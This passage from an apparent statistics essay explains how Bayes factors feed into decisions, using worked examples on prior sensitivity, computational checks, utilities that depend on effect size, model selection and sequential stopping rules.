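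Datta and colleagues prefer to report the Bayes factor as a function of the effect size expected under H1. In their example, 100 measurements give an estimate one standard error from zero. The data favour H0 by a factor of about 3 if the expected effect is about 0.12 standard deviations, and by a factor of about 150 if it is 0.5. A decision-maker can convert each Bayes factor on such a curve into a break-even prior.

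The prior under the rival hypothesis matters too. *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) is about process tracing, in which researchers weigh pieces of evidence for and against an explanation of a single case. Suppose nine pieces favour the explanation and three count against it. The Bayes factor is 20.67 if the rival explanation spreads its weight evenly over chances from zero to one half that a piece of evidence favours the main explanation. If a critic puts all the rival's weight on exactly one half, the Bayes factor drops to 2.73. No other choice of weights for the rival gives a lower value, so a claim that holds under this one holds under any of them. With k = 3.67, the change raises the break-even prior probability of the main explanation from 0.15 to 0.57.

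### Improper priors

Some Bayesians use an improper prior under H1, such as one that gives every real number the same density c. This density integrates to infinity, so it is not a probability distribution, and c is arbitrary. Doubling c doubles the marginal likelihood of H1 but leaves that of a point hypothesis H0 unchanged, so BF10 can take any positive value depending on the choice of c.

Interval hypotheses can avoid this problem. In an example from Schwaferts and Augustin, H0 is that a mean lies between −1 and 1, and H1 is that it lies outside that range. Ten measurements with a known standard deviation of 1 average 0.5. With a flat prior, the posterior for the mean is a normal distribution around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.32, and 94% of it lies between −1 and 1. The constant c cancels because one prior covers both hypotheses. The posterior odds of H1 are about 0.06, so anyone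 whose k is above 0.06 should act on H0. The Bayes factor remains undefined because the prior odds of H1 are infinite. Schwaferts and Augustin doubt that a flat prior expresses ignorance.

### The reading-time study

Schad and colleagues show how much this matters with a real experiment. "The key to the cabinets are in the kitchen" is ungrammatical, whether the noun is "cabinets" or "cabinet". Yet people tend to read "are" faster after "cabinets", perhaps because the nearby plural makes the plural verb seem right. The experiment measured this difference in 32 people.

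Schad and colleagues based the within-model prior on a meta-analysis, which estimated the effect at 22 milliseconds, with a 95% interval from 9 to 36. With a narrow prior around that value, BF10 was 6.7. When they instead used ten priors with mean zero and different widths, BF10 stayed between 1/3 and 3.

The table shows the break-even priors for the two cost ratios implied by the illustrative utilities of Schad and colleagues.

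| BF10 | Break-even prior, k = 3.67 | Break-even prior, k = 1.33 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| 1/3 | 0.92 | 0.80 |

With k = 3.67 and even prior odds, a researcher should claim the effect if BF10 is 6 but not if it is 2, so the decision here depends only on the within-model prior.

I would trust neither end of this range.

The 6.7 is probably too high, because the meta-analysis already included this experiment and so used the same data twice. Schad and colleagues acknowledge this and say they only wanted to illustrate the method. They also note that most studies in the meta-analysis were small and that journals tend to publish larger estimates, which is a reason to widen the prior. The priors with mean zero err in the other direction, because half their probability is on slower reading. Removing that half could at most double BF10. A sensible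 compromise is a somewhat wider prior based on a meta-analysis that excludes this experiment.

Schad and colleagues also examined ten data sets on the same effect. With the widest prior, nine of the ten gave at least moderate evidence for H0. When they pooled them in a meta-analysis, BF10 was above 100, which puts the break-even prior below 0.04. A researcher who used the widest prior and acted on one study at a time would usually have decided against an effect that the pooled data strongly support.

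### Errors in the computation

For most realistic models, nobody can calculate the marginal likelihood exactly, so software estimates the Bayes factor from thousands of random draws from the posterior distribution of the parameters.

The Savage–Dickey method works when H0 is the same as H1 except that it fixes one parameter, for example at zero. BF10 is then the prior density at that value divided by the posterior density there, both under H1. In the coin example, the prior density at θ = 1/2 is 1. After 15 heads in 20 flips, the posterior density there is 0.31, so BF10 is 1/0.31, or 3.2, as before. The estimate becomes unreliable when the posterior is far from the fixed value. After 20 heads in 20 flips, only about one posterior draw in 280,000 would fall below 0.55, so a program with 10,000 draws would have almost none near 1/2 for estimating the density there. The result will correctly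 show overwhelming evidence for bias, but the size of the estimated Bayes factor will be mostly noise.

Bridge sampling estimates the marginal likelihood of each model separately, so it also works when neither model is a special case of the other. It needs many more draws than ordinary estimation. Schad and colleagues analysed one simulated data set 100 times and found that bridge sampling gave stable results with 10,000 draws but less stable results with 2,000, the default in the program they used. In another of their simulations, it returned a negative Bayes factor, although a Bayes factor cannot be negative.

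The simplest check is to rerun the analysis. Four more runs on the reading-time data gave Bayes factors between 6.39 and 6.60. With k = 3.67, the difference between 6.39 and the original 6.74 moves the break-even prior by about 0.01, far less than the within-model prior does.

Repeated runs can agree and still all be wrong. Simulation-based calibration can expose such errors. The analyst picks H0 or H1 at random according to the prior odds, draws parameters from that model's prior, simulates a data set and computes the posterior probability of H1. Over several hundred rounds, the average posterior probability should be close to the prior probability of H1, because the two are equal in expectation when the computation is correct.

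Schad and colleagues did this 500 times with even prior odds, and the average posterior probability of an effect was 49.9%. When they repeated it with a model that wrongly assumed the effect was the same size in everyone, the average rose to 58.6%, so the analysis was biased towards claiming an effect. Bridge sampling and the Savage–Dickey method gave the same figure, so the model was probably the cause.

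Errors that cancel out don't show up in an average. A program that exaggerated the evidence equally in both directions might still average 50% while giving a probability of 0.9 to hypotheses that are true only 75% of the time. Someone with a cut-off of 0.786 would make claims that the evidence doesn't justify. Schad and Modrák (2024), in *How accurate are Bayes factor-based null hypothesis tests?*, therefore also check whether H1 is true in 90% of the cases where the program gives it a probability of 0.9, and likewise for other probabilities. For three common designs in psychology, they found that bridge sampling was accurate when the software gave no warning, but could be biased and erratic when it did.

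Data simulated from wide priors may look little like the real data. *Posterior SBC* (2025) describes a form of calibration conditional on the observed data, but it tests parameter posteriors, not Bayes factors. All these checks take a lot of computing time, and Schad and colleagues suggest doing the full set once for a research programme with similar experiments.

### When no candidate model is true

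Posterior model probabilities are relative to the models compared, so a false model can have a high one. Suppose two models of a coin put the chance of heads, θ, at 0.5 and 0.8, the real chance is 0.7, and 100 flips give 70 heads. The Bayes factor is 224 in favour of θ = 0.8, and with even prior odds that model has a posterior probability of 0.996. The model is still false, and its high probability only means that it is almost certainly the better of the two.

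Whether that is good enough depends on the action. Someone who only has to decide whether to stop using the coin for fair draws will decide correctly. But suppose a bet pays $1 for each head and costs $3 for each tail, so it is worth taking only if θ is above 0.75. Under the favoured model, the bet gains an average of 20 cents per flip, but it actually loses an average of 20 cents.

Checking the model against the data would have given a warning, because 100 flips would produce 70 heads or fewer only about 1% of the time if θ were 0.8. Schad and colleagues ran similar checks on their reading-time model, which reproduced the average reading time and the average effect well but underestimated how much reading times vary. That error matters more for some decisions than for others.

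If we add a better model, in which every θ between 0 and 1 is equally plausible, and give all three models equal prior probabilities, the new model gets a posterior probability of 0.66 and that of θ = 0.8 drops to 0.34. Averaged over the models, the bet now has an expected loss of about 7 cents per flip, so the bettor should decline.

Kamary and colleagues instead treat each observation as coming from one model with probability α and from the other with probability 1 − α, and estimate α. If one model is right, the estimate moves towards 0 or 1 as data accumulate. In the coin example it would settle near 2/3, because a mixture that takes two-thirds of flips from the 0.8 model and one-third from the 0.5 model produces heads 70% of the time. A value in the middle suggests that neither model is adequate. The method needs no prior model probabilities, and it allows improper priors if the models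 share parameters with the same meaning. However, α is not the probability that a model is true, so comparing it with k/(1 + k) would be a mistake. A decision-maker would have to define losses for the mixture itself.

### Reusing a published Bayes factor

A published Bayes factor is useful only if its parameter, hypotheses and within-model priors suit the new decision, as the aspirin example showed. If only the within-model priors are unsuitable and the paper reports an estimate and its standard error, the formula above can often give a rough replacement Bayes factor.

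Before using a published Bayes factor, a reader should check whether H0 or H1 is on top of the ratio and whether the value is a logarithm. Published posterior probabilities usually assume even prior odds. If a paper reports a probability of 0.87 for H1 on that assumption, BF10 is 6.7, and a reader whose prior probability for H1 is 0.2 should arrive at a posterior probability of 0.63. The reader's prior odds must also leave out the study itself. A doctor who bases the prior odds that a drug works on a trial and then multiplies them by the trial's Bayes factor counts the trial twice. The paper should also report the method used to compute the Bayes factor, whether repeated runs agreed and whether the software gave any warnings.

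Multiplying the Bayes factors from two studies of the same question is usually wrong, because the first study's data should update the within-model prior under H1 before the second Bayes factor is calculated. Suppose two people each flip the same coin 20 times, get 15 heads and report a BF10 of 3.2. The product is 10.4, but 30 heads in 40 flips give a BF10 of 31.6. With prior odds of 1 to 5 and k = 3.67, we would keep using the coin if we relied on the product, but call it biased if we used the correct Bayes factor.

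## Costs that depend on the size of the effect

The cost ratio k treats all false claims as equally bad and all missed claims as equally bad, which is wrong for many decisions. A company that passes up a method that would have doubled its sales loses far more than one that passes up a method that would have raised them by 1%. Kadane and Dickey worked out how this affects the Bayes factor.

### When the Bayes factor is enough

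Let V(θ) be how much better it is to act on H1 than on H0 when the parameter's true value is θ. Acting on H1 has the higher expected utility when

$$P(H_1 \mid D)\,\bar V_1 + P(H_0 \mid D)\,\bar V_0 > 0$$

where V̄₁ and V̄₀ are the averages of V over the posterior distribution of θ under each hypothesis. If V̄₁ is positive and V̄₀ is negative, we can rearrange this to

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid D)}{P(H_0 \mid D)} > \frac{-\bar V_0}{\bar V_1}$$

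This rule has the same form as the old one, with k on the right-hand side. But k now depends on the data, because V̄₁ and V̄₀ are posterior averages, so it can't be fixed before the study.

The exception is when V is constant within a hypothesis. By Kadane and Dickey's theorem, the average of V over a hypothesis is the same for every distribution of θ within it if and only if V is constant there. To see why V must be constant, suppose it is larger at θ₁ than at θ₂, and both values belong to H1. Since V is continuous, there is a small interval around each value such that V is larger everywhere in the first interval than anywhere in the second. A posterior that lies in the first interval then gives a larger average than one in the second. Large data sets typically produce posteriors almost this narrow, so different data lead to different values of k.

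The Bayes factor is therefore an adequate summary of the data only if V is constant within each hypothesis. When H0 is a single point, such as "exactly no effect", only H1 can violate this condition. Kadane and Dickey write that such a constant utility "cannot be close to correct for the most common problems", because it nearly always matters whether a wrongly accepted hypothesis is almost right or far off.

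Suppose H1 gives the effect of a new fertiliser a prior that is symmetric around zero. An estimate that the fertiliser raises yields by 0.3 tonnes then gives the same BF10 as an equally precise estimate that it lowers them by 0.3 tonnes, but a farmer should buy the fertiliser only in the first case, if at all.

### A large Bayes factor for a small effect

The sign of an effect is easy to check, but its size can also reverse a decision. Suppose adopting a new method costs 20 and brings in 100 for each unit of effect. The prior odds are even, and H0 is that the effect is zero. The table compares the results of two studies.

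| | Study A | Study B |
|---|---|---|
| BF10 | 50 | 2 |
| P(H1 \| D) | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| Expected effect if H1 is true | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Expected benefit | 9.8 | 40 |
| Expected gain after the cost of 20 | −10.2 | 20 |

Any common Bayes factor threshold favours adopting the method after study A but not after study B, and both decisions are wrong. In study A the method almost certainly works, but its benefit is smaller than the cost of adopting it. Even if H1 were certain to be true, adoption would result in a loss of 10.

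Ordinary data can produce such results. Suppose individual measurements have a standard deviation of 1, and H1 gives the effect a normal prior with mean zero and standard deviation 1. Then 1,515 measurements that average 0.10 produce roughly the result of study A, and 9 measurements that average 0.67 produce roughly that of study B.

If m is the expected effect under H1, the cost ratio in this example is 20/(100m − 20). It is 0.5 when m is 0.6, 2 when m is 0.3 and 20 when m is 0.21. When m is 0.2 or less, no Bayes factor is large enough to justify choosing H1.

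The theorem still allows a cut-off that works for one particular design. If the sample size and the prior are fixed and the estimate is positive, a larger estimate raises both BF10 and the expected effect, so some value of BF10 separates the studies that justify adoption from those that don't. That value is about 0.83 with 9 measurements and about 380 billion with 1,515. These cut-offs are unnecessary, though, because anyone able to calculate them could decide directly from the expected gain.

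### Averaging the utility

The general method is to average the utility of each action over the posterior distribution within each model, and then over the models:

$$EU(a) = \sum_{j} P(H_j \mid D) \int U(a,\theta)\,\pi(\theta \mid D, H_j)\,d\theta$$

The integral is easy to compute. For each model, the analyst calculates the utility of the action at each posterior draw and takes the mean. The analyst then averages these means across models, weighting each by the model's posterior probability.

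If the utility is a straight line in θ, as in the example above, only the expected effect matters. Otherwise the whole distribution of the effect matters. Suppose the new method's benefit can't exceed 40, and that under H1 the effect is equally likely to be 0.2 or 1. The benefit is then either 20 or 40, so it averages 30, whereas an effect equal to the expected value of 0.6 would give a benefit of 40.

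In *Some Home Truths About Hypothesis and Significance Testing*, Draper (2016) applies the same reasoning to a company that has to decide, after a mid-stage trial of a drug for high blood pressure, whether to pay for a large final trial. Draper calls this a decision that involves the drug's effect, not an inference about it, and thinks a sensible utility should rise smoothly over a wide range of average falls in blood pressure. A test of "no effect" instead implies a utility that jumps at zero and is flat everywhere else.

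*Scalable Decisions using a Bayesian Decision-Theoretic Approach* (Ng and Imbens, 2026) describes a version for supply chain experiments at Amazon. A new policy may raise revenue but also require more investment, so the experimenters state how much of one they would trade for the other. Earlier experiments supply the prior for the effects. The company launches the policy if launching it has a lower expected loss than rolling it back.

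But their formula counts the policy's benefit twice, by subtracting it from the launch cost and adding it to the rollback cost. The analyst in the aspirin example made the same mistake by counting the same heart attacks under both actions. If launching costs 20 and rolling back costs nothing, the formula recommends launching any policy with an expected benefit above 10, even though a policy with an expected benefit of 15 would lose 5 on average.

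Ng and Imbens use one continuous distribution for the effects, with no H0, so they need no Bayes factor. Giving H0 its own probability can greatly change the expected gain from adoption. In study B, the expected gain is 20 if H0 has a prior probability of one half and about 40 if H0 is left out. If the prior standard deviation under H1 is 100 instead of 1, the expected gain without H0 is 47, but with H0 adoption has an expected loss of 18, because such a vague prior lowers BF10 to 0.025. A decision-maker who doesn't believe that the effect could be exactly zero should leave H0 out, which also removes most of this sensitivity to the prior.

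### Interval hypotheses

Another response is to replace "exactly zero" with a range of negligible effects. Evans and Jang (2024), in *Relative Belief Inferences from Decision Theory*, ask the researcher to specify the difference that matters, δ, so that two values within δ of each other are equivalent for the purpose at hand. H0 then becomes an interval of width δ around the original value. They argue that such a δ always exists because all measurements have finite accuracy.

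Kadane and Dickey doubt that very narrow intervals help. They start with the hypothesis that a quantity is normally distributed with mean 10 and variance 1, then let the mean be anywhere from 9.950 to 10.049 and the variance anywhere from 0.950 to 1.049. The hypothesis is no longer certainly false, but it is still extremely unlikely, so a test with a large enough sample will still reject it. Wider intervals are more probable but less informative.

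An interval is more useful if its border is the point at which the best action changes, as in the aspirin example. In the example of the new method, the border is an effect of 0.2. H1 then contains only effects large enough to pay for the method, which rules out mistakes like adoption after study A. But V still varies within each hypothesis, so the probability of H1 can't settle the decision alone:

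- If the effect is 0.25 with probability 0.7 and −0.5 with probability 0.3, H1 is more likely than not. The expected effect is only 0.025, and adoption loses 17.5 on average.
- If the effect is 0.1 with probability 0.6 and 0.8 with probability 0.4, H1 is less likely than not. The expected effect is 0.38, and adoption gains 18.

Kadane and Dickey also tried to work backwards from a reasonable utility to a hypothesis that a Bayes factor could test. Suppose a researcher must estimate θ, pays the squared error of the estimate, and gets a reward of 0.04 for simply declaring that θ is 0. If the best estimate is 0.3, declaring 0 turns out better whenever the true θ is below about 0.22. If the best estimate is 0.6, the border is 0.33. So the "hypothesis" is a half-line that stretches to minus infinity, and its border moves with the data. They gave up on the attempt and concluded that either the Bayesian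 approach or classical hypothesis testing had to go. (The decision itself is simple. The researcher should declare 0 when the best estimate is within 0.2 of it, since 0.2² = 0.04.)

### A loss function for reporting a finding

Sometimes the choice is between reporting a finding and saying nothing. Rice (2010), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formulation of Fisher’s Approach to Testing*, proposes a continuous loss for this choice. The loss is (θ − d)² if the researcher reports an estimate d of the effect θ, and γ(θ − θ₀)² if the researcher says nothing. Here θ₀ is a value that nobody would mind missing, usually zero, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. The loss from saying nothing is therefore almost zero for a tiny effect and grows as the effect gets larger.

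The best estimate to report is the posterior mean, and its expected squared error is the posterior variance. With θ₀ = 0, the expected loss from silence is γ times the sum of the posterior variance and the squared posterior mean. The researcher should therefore report when

$$\frac{(\text{posterior mean})^2}{\text{posterior variance}} \ge \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}$$

When γ is about 0.21, the right-hand side is 3.84, or 1.96², and in large samples the rule is almost the same as the usual two-sided 5% test. That test therefore suits someone who thinks missing an effect of 1 is as bad as reporting it with an error of about 0.45. In another example from Rice, missing an effect of 3 is as bad as an error of 2, so γ is 4/9 and an estimate only 1.12 standard deviations from zero is worth reporting.

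This rule needs no prior probability for "exactly zero", and reporting nothing doesn't mean that H0 is true. Rice compares it to studies that scan the whole genome for variants linked to a disease, where researchers follow up the promising variants and make no claim about the rest. He also applied the rule to every possible result of a standard genetic test for inbreeding in 200 people, using a prior that gave zero probability to exactly no inbreeding. Even so, when there was no inbreeding, the rule's rate of false reports was better behaved than that of the usual chi-squared test.

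Rice's argument is a good reply to the charge that significance tests correspond to no utility function, but it justifies a 5% test only for a researcher whose costs have this shape. If we leave H0 out, the ratio on the left is about 15 for study A and 3.6 for study B. With a γ of 0.21, a researcher following the rule would therefore report study A but not study B, which is the reverse of the decision about adoption. Rice's loss penalises an imprecise report, and study B is imprecise. A buyer can tolerate the imprecision because the expected gain is large.

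### A loss measured in information

Bernardo and Rueda (2002), in *Bayesian Hypothesis Testing*, treat a test as a decision about whether a simpler model, with θ fixed at θ₀, can stand in for the full one. They show that the usual Bayes factor rule is the special case in which V is −1 if θ equals θ₀ and +1 otherwise. They replace this step with

$$V(\theta) = \delta(\theta_0,\theta) - d^*$$

Here d* is the advantage of working with the simpler model when it is true, and δ measures how different the two models' predictions are. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average log-likelihood ratio in favour of the true model. Its value depends on which model is true, and δ is the smaller of the two values. A δ of 2.5 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 12, and a δ of 5 to about 150.

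When the data are normally distributed with a known standard deviation and the prior on the mean is flat, the posterior average of δ is (1 + z²)/2, where z is the number of standard errors between the estimate and θ₀. This average is 2.42 for an estimate 1.96 standard errors from θ₀ and 5 for one 3 standard errors away. Bernardo and Rueda suggest treating 2.5 as mild evidence against the simpler model and 5 as significant evidence.

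With this approach, the answer doesn't depend on whether one measures, say, a variance or a standard deviation. Improper priors cause no trouble because no hypothesis needs its own marginal likelihood. Bernardo (2019), in *Integrated Objective Bayesian Estimation and Hypothesis Testing*, adds that with a continuous loss the same prior can serve for both estimation and testing.

Evans and Jang see another advantage in deriving the loss from the model itself. Researchers can check a model and a prior against the data, but they can't check a separately chosen loss function that way, which Evans and Jang consider a possible flaw in decision theory. I don't find this objection very strong when the loss comes from outside the study. The figure of 20 for adopting the new method, for example, can come from an invoice, and it would be odd to expect the experiment to confirm it.

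An information loss may not measure what the decision-maker cares about. For normal data, δ is n/2 times the squared standardised effect, so it grows with the sample size even if the effect stays the same. Study A scores about 8 and study B about 2.5, so the criterion again ranks them in the opposite order from a buyer. Bernardo and Rueda say that d* depends on the context, but they intend their values of 2.5 and 5 for every problem, so these are also conventional thresholds.

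### Forecasts

The cost of a prediction nearly always depends on the size of its error, since a forecast that is off by 10 is worse than one that is off by 1. Suppose a forecaster's cost is the squared error, minus a reward of 0.04 for ignoring the effect and always predicting zero, perhaps because this avoids having to measure something. Kadane and Dickey show that the evidence needed to include the effect then grows in proportion to the sample size. The table gives the value that z² must exceed under three rules, with the same prior under H1 as before.

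| | 9 measurements | 1,515 measurements |
|---|---|---|
| 5% test | 3.84 | 3.84 |
| BF10 above 1 | 2.6 | 7.3 |
| Prediction with a reward of 0.04 | 0.44 | 61 |
| z² in studies B and A | 4.0 | 15 |

In study A, both the 5% test and the Bayes factor reject the model with no effect, but the forecaster should still use that model. Kadane and Dickey conclude that a person can coherently prefer a simple model while knowing that it is false. They add that the reward is essential, because without it a forecaster with a continuous prior would never drop a variable that costs nothing to measure.

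When there are several models and no reward for simplicity, the best forecast under squared error is the average of their forecasts, weighted by the models' posterior probabilities. Any other forecast has an extra expected loss equal to its squared distance from this average. So if a person has to use just one model, the best is the one whose forecasts are closest to the average.

If the cost is the square of the forecast error, the best single model is the one whose forecast is closest to the average forecast, weighted by the models' probabilities. With two models, this is the more probable one, but with three it may not be. Suppose models with probabilities of 0.40, 0.25 and 0.35 forecast 0, 6 and 10. The average forecast is 5, and the least probable model, which forecasts 6, is closest to it.

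### The median probability model

Barbieri and Berger (2004), in *Optimal Predictive Model Selection*, looked for a way to identify the best single model using only posterior probabilities. They considered regression models that differ in which explanatory variables they include. The posterior inclusion probability of a variable, p, is the total probability of all the models that contain it. The median probability model consists of every variable whose p is at least one half.

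When the variables are uncorrelated and each coefficient has the same estimate in every model that includes it, the extra loss from using a single model is a sum with one term for each variable. Each term is proportional to (1 − p)² if the model includes the variable and to p² if it doesn't, where p is the variable's posterior inclusion probability. Including a variable is therefore better when p is above one half, regardless of which other variables are included. Barbieri and Berger also prove the result for nested models, such as polynomials of increasing degree, under other conditions.

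One example uses a well-known data set of 13 observations and four possible explanatory variables. The table lists the seven most probable of the 16 models and the extra loss from using each one instead of the model average.

| Variables in the model | Posterior probability | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 0.275 | 8.19 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 0.191 | 0.18 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.171 | 1.21 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 0.160 | 1.71 |
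| 1, 4 | 0.108 | 29.73 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.050 | 0.47 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 0.041 | 20.42 |

The most probable model contains variables 1 and 2. But the inclusion probabilities of the four variables are 0.955, 0.728, 0.426 and 0.553, so the median probability model also contains variable 4. The median probability model's extra loss is 0.18, compared with 8.19 for the most probable model. The model with all four variables has a probability of 0.05, but it also forecasts much better than the most probable one. The variables in this data set are highly correlated, so the theorem doesn't apply, but the median probability model is still the best of the 16.

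The median probability model also did well when every candidate model was false. In 1,000 simulated data sets of 30 observations each, the true curve was a logarithm and the candidates were polynomials. With one choice of prior, the average loss was 0.99 for the most probable model, 0.89 for the median probability model and 0.84 for the weighted average of all the models.

The median probability model can fail badly when variables are near copies of one another. Suppose three variables are almost identical, each predicts the outcome very well, and each candidate model contains at most one of them. Each variable gets a probability of about one third, so the median probability model leaves out all three and forecasts very poorly. *The Median Probability Model and Correlated Variables* (2018) finds that the best model in such cases depends on the probability that at least one of the copies belongs,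 which is close to 1 in this example.

The median probability model may also be missing from the list of candidates. *A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian Prediction* (2023) describes an alternative that avoids this problem, the posterior weighted median, which is the median of the forecasts weighted by the models' posterior probabilities. It is the best forecast if the loss is the absolute error instead of the squared error. In the example with forecasts of 0, 6 and 10, it is 6. A researcher should normally use the full average, and needs a single model only if something rules the average out, such as the cost of measuring every variable for each new forecast.

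### When two values are enough

A loss table with two values is still sometimes right, because some problems have no size of effect to average over. A patient either has an infection or doesn't, and a coin may come from one of two known batches. Bernardo and Rueda accept such a table when the candidates are a few fully specified models and one of them is true. They add that a Bayes factor suits a continuous parameter only if someone has a strong prior belief in one particular value.

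A continuous loss can be unsuitable when the question is whether an effect exists. A reader gave an example in the discussion under Gelman's post *Ken Rice presents a unifying approach to statistical inference and hypothesis testing*. The reader was counting rare events and had observed one, although the known background would produce any events only about once in a million times. Rice's rule nevertheless recommended saying nothing. With a flat prior, the posterior mean and variance of the signal's rate are both 2, so the squared mean divided by the variance is 2²/2 = 2, well below the threshold of 3.84. Rice confirmed the calculation and explained that the rate is still very uncertain. He suggested that the reader's loss might depend only on whether there is a signal. If so, the reader should use two values and a Bayes factor.

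Rice thinks the size of an effect should usually matter to some extent. He writes that missing a modest improvement over a sugar pill is bad, but missing the next penicillin is worse.

A utility that depends on the size of the effect can be as easy to state in advance as a two-value loss. "Costs 20 and brings in 100 per unit" is also two numbers, and a researcher can preregister them as easily as a k of 2. They may even be easier to defend, because someone who sets k to 2 has to decide what a typical missed effect is worth. Two-value losses do make published results easier to reuse. Readers with different costs can apply their own k to a published Bayes factor, but to average a continuous utility they also need the posterior distribution of the effect under H1, or at least its mean if the utility is a straight line.

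To check whether the simplification is safe, the researcher can calculate k for the smallest and largest effects plausible under H1. In the example of the new method, if H1 allows only effects between 0.5 and 0.7, k lies between 0.4 and 0.67, and using a single value of k will rarely change the decision. If H1 allows effects from 0.21 to 0.7, k ranges from 0.4 to 20, and the researcher should average the utility instead.

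## Deciding whether to collect more data

Earlier we assumed a fixed cost for waiting. When waiting means collecting more data, we can calculate its cost from the cost of the data and how much we expect the data to improve the decision.

### What an observation is worth

Suppose H0 and H1 are equally probable, acting on the wrong one costs 100, and each observation points to the true hypothesis with probability 0.8. With no data, either action has an expected loss of 50. After one observation, the favoured hypothesis has a probability of 0.8, and acting on it has an expected loss of 20. The observation is therefore worth 30. This reduction is called the expected value of sample information (EVSI). For data Z that we have not yet collected,

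$$\text{EVSI} = \min_a E[L(a)] \;-\; E_Z\!\left[\min_a E[L(a)\mid Z]\right]$$

The first term is the expected loss of the best action now. For the second, we find the best action after each possible result and average the expected losses, weighting each by the probability of that result. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* subtracts the cost of the study from the difference between the two terms to get the expected net benefit of sampling. The table shows this calculation for our example, with a cost of 1 per observation.

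| Observations | Expected loss | Value of the data | Expected loss plus price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 1 | 20 | 30 | 21 |
| 2 | 20 | 30 | 22 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 39.6 | 13.4 |
| 5 | 5.8 | 44.2 | 10.8 |
| 7 | 3.3 | 46.7 | 10.3 |
| 9 | 2.0 | 48.0 | 11.0 |

If we have to fix the number of observations in advance, seven is best.

The second observation has no value because it can't make the other choice better than the original. It agrees with the first 68% of the time, which lowers the expected loss to 5.9. Otherwise it cancels the first and raises the expected loss to 50, but the odds are then even and the original choice is still as good as the other. The average expected loss stays at 20. *Sequential Decisions* gives a basic theorem that waiting for free evidence is strictly better if that evidence might change the decision. The second observation alone doesn't meet this condition,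 but the second and third together do.

So it is a mistake to consider only whether the next observation is worth its cost. A researcher who did so would stop after one observation, however little the second cost, and would miss a fall in expected loss from 20 to 10.4. Some methods for choosing experiments automatically look only one step ahead. *Optimal Stopping for Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design* (2025) adds that when the researcher also chooses which experiment to run next, adding a "stop" option to an existing method is not enough, because the best experiment and the best time to stop depend on each other.

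### Working backwards

Suppose we can collect at most three observations. Collecting all three at once is wasteful, because the third can't change the decision if the first two agree. Deciding after each observation whether to collect another avoids this waste. Backward induction finds the best plan by starting with the last decision and working backward.

- After two observations that agree, acting has an expected loss of 5.9. A third would cost 1 and change nothing, so we should stop.
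- After two that disagree, acting has an expected loss of 50. A third costs 1 and lowers the expected loss to 20, for a total of 21, so we should buy it.
- After one observation, acting has an expected loss of 20. Continuing costs 1 and leads to 5.9 with probability 0.68 or 21 with probability 0.32, for a total of 11.7, so we should continue.
- Before any data, acting has an expected loss of 50, and starting has a total of 12.7.

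Buying all three in advance has a total of 13.4, so the option to stop early saves 0.7.

The saving is larger if there is no limit. Heesen (2013), in *How Much Evidence Should One Collect?*, solves this problem exactly for two equally bad errors. With even prior odds, the best plan is to continue until one hypothesis leads by some number m of observations. If an error costs L and an observation costs c, the expected total in our example is

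$$\frac{L}{1+4^m} + c\,\frac{m}{0.6}\cdot\frac{4^m-1}{4^m+1}$$

The first term is the expected loss from a wrong decision, and the second is the price times the average number of observations.

| Stop at a lead of | Probability of error | Average observations | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1 | 21 |
| 2 | 5.9% | 2.9 | 8.8 |
| 3 | 1.5% | 4.8 | 6.4 |
| 4 | 0.4% | 6.6 | 7.0 |

Stopping at a lead of three gives a total cost of 6.4, compared with 10.3 for the best fixed number of observations. At a lead of two, one more observation can't change the decision, but continuing still lowers the expected total cost from 5.9 to 3.4.

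For complicated studies this calculation can take a lot of computing, but *A Pragmatic Bayesian Adaptive Trial Design Based on the Value of Information* gives a shortcut for clinical trials. No data can be worth more than perfect information, so a trial can stop if perfect information would be worth less than the cost of continuing. In our example, the value of perfect information is the current expected loss. At a lead of four it is 0.39, which is less than the cost of one observation, so we should stop without calculating further. At a lead of three it is 1.54, so we need the full calculation, which shows that we should stop there too.

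### Why the best policy is a pair of thresholds

In the example, each observation multiplies or divides BF10 by 4. A lead of three therefore gives a BF10 of 64 or 1/64, and the best policy is to collect data until BF10 reaches one of these values.

The same kind of policy is best for any two fully specified hypotheses, as long as the observations are independent and equally costly and the cost of each error is fixed. Coleman's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* traces the problem to the Second World War, when Milton Friedman and W. Allen Wallis worked for the US government's Statistical Research Group. Abraham Wald responded by inventing sequential analysis. *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems* (Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick, 1949) then characterised the best policy for a general choice between stopping and sampling, and gave explicit solutions for two actions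 and a constant cost per observation.

We should act on H0 when P(H1 | D) is below one boundary, act on H1 when it is above a higher one, and keep sampling in between. Any complete plan for sampling and acting has one average cost if H0 is true and another if H1 is true, so its expected cost is a straight line when plotted against P(H1 | D). The best achievable cost at each probability is the lowest of all these lines, which together form an arch. Acting on H0 immediately is one of the lines, so the arch is never above it. The two touch where P(H1 | D) is 0, and once the arch drops below the line, it can't come back up to meet it. Acting on H0 is therefore best only from 0 up to some probability. By the same argument, acting on H1 is best only from some higher probability up to 1. If there is no deadline, we face the same problem after every observation, so the two boundaries don't move.

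The best policy therefore again uses thresholds on the Bayes factor, but the costs and the prior odds now determine them. If a false claim costs 400 and a missed claim 100, the best policy in the example is to claim H1 when BF10 reaches 256 and to act on H0 when it falls to 1/64. If both errors cost 100 but the prior odds are 1 to 4, the boundaries on the posterior odds remain 64 and 1/64, so the thresholds on BF10 become 256 and 1/16. With these costs, if the prior odds are 1 to 64 or lower, the best policy is to act on H0 without collecting any data.

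Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved a version that can be stated without priors or costs. Among all tests with the same or lower error rates, the test with two thresholds needs the fewest observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true. The lecture notes *Proof of optimality of the SPRT* (2003) point out that the proof still uses priors and losses.

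The reason for stopping data collection doesn't change the best action, as in Savage's example of the red-eyed flies. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, counts this among the long-term implications of work by Blackwell and colleagues. But the stopping rule affects how often we make a false claim.

### Ville's inequality

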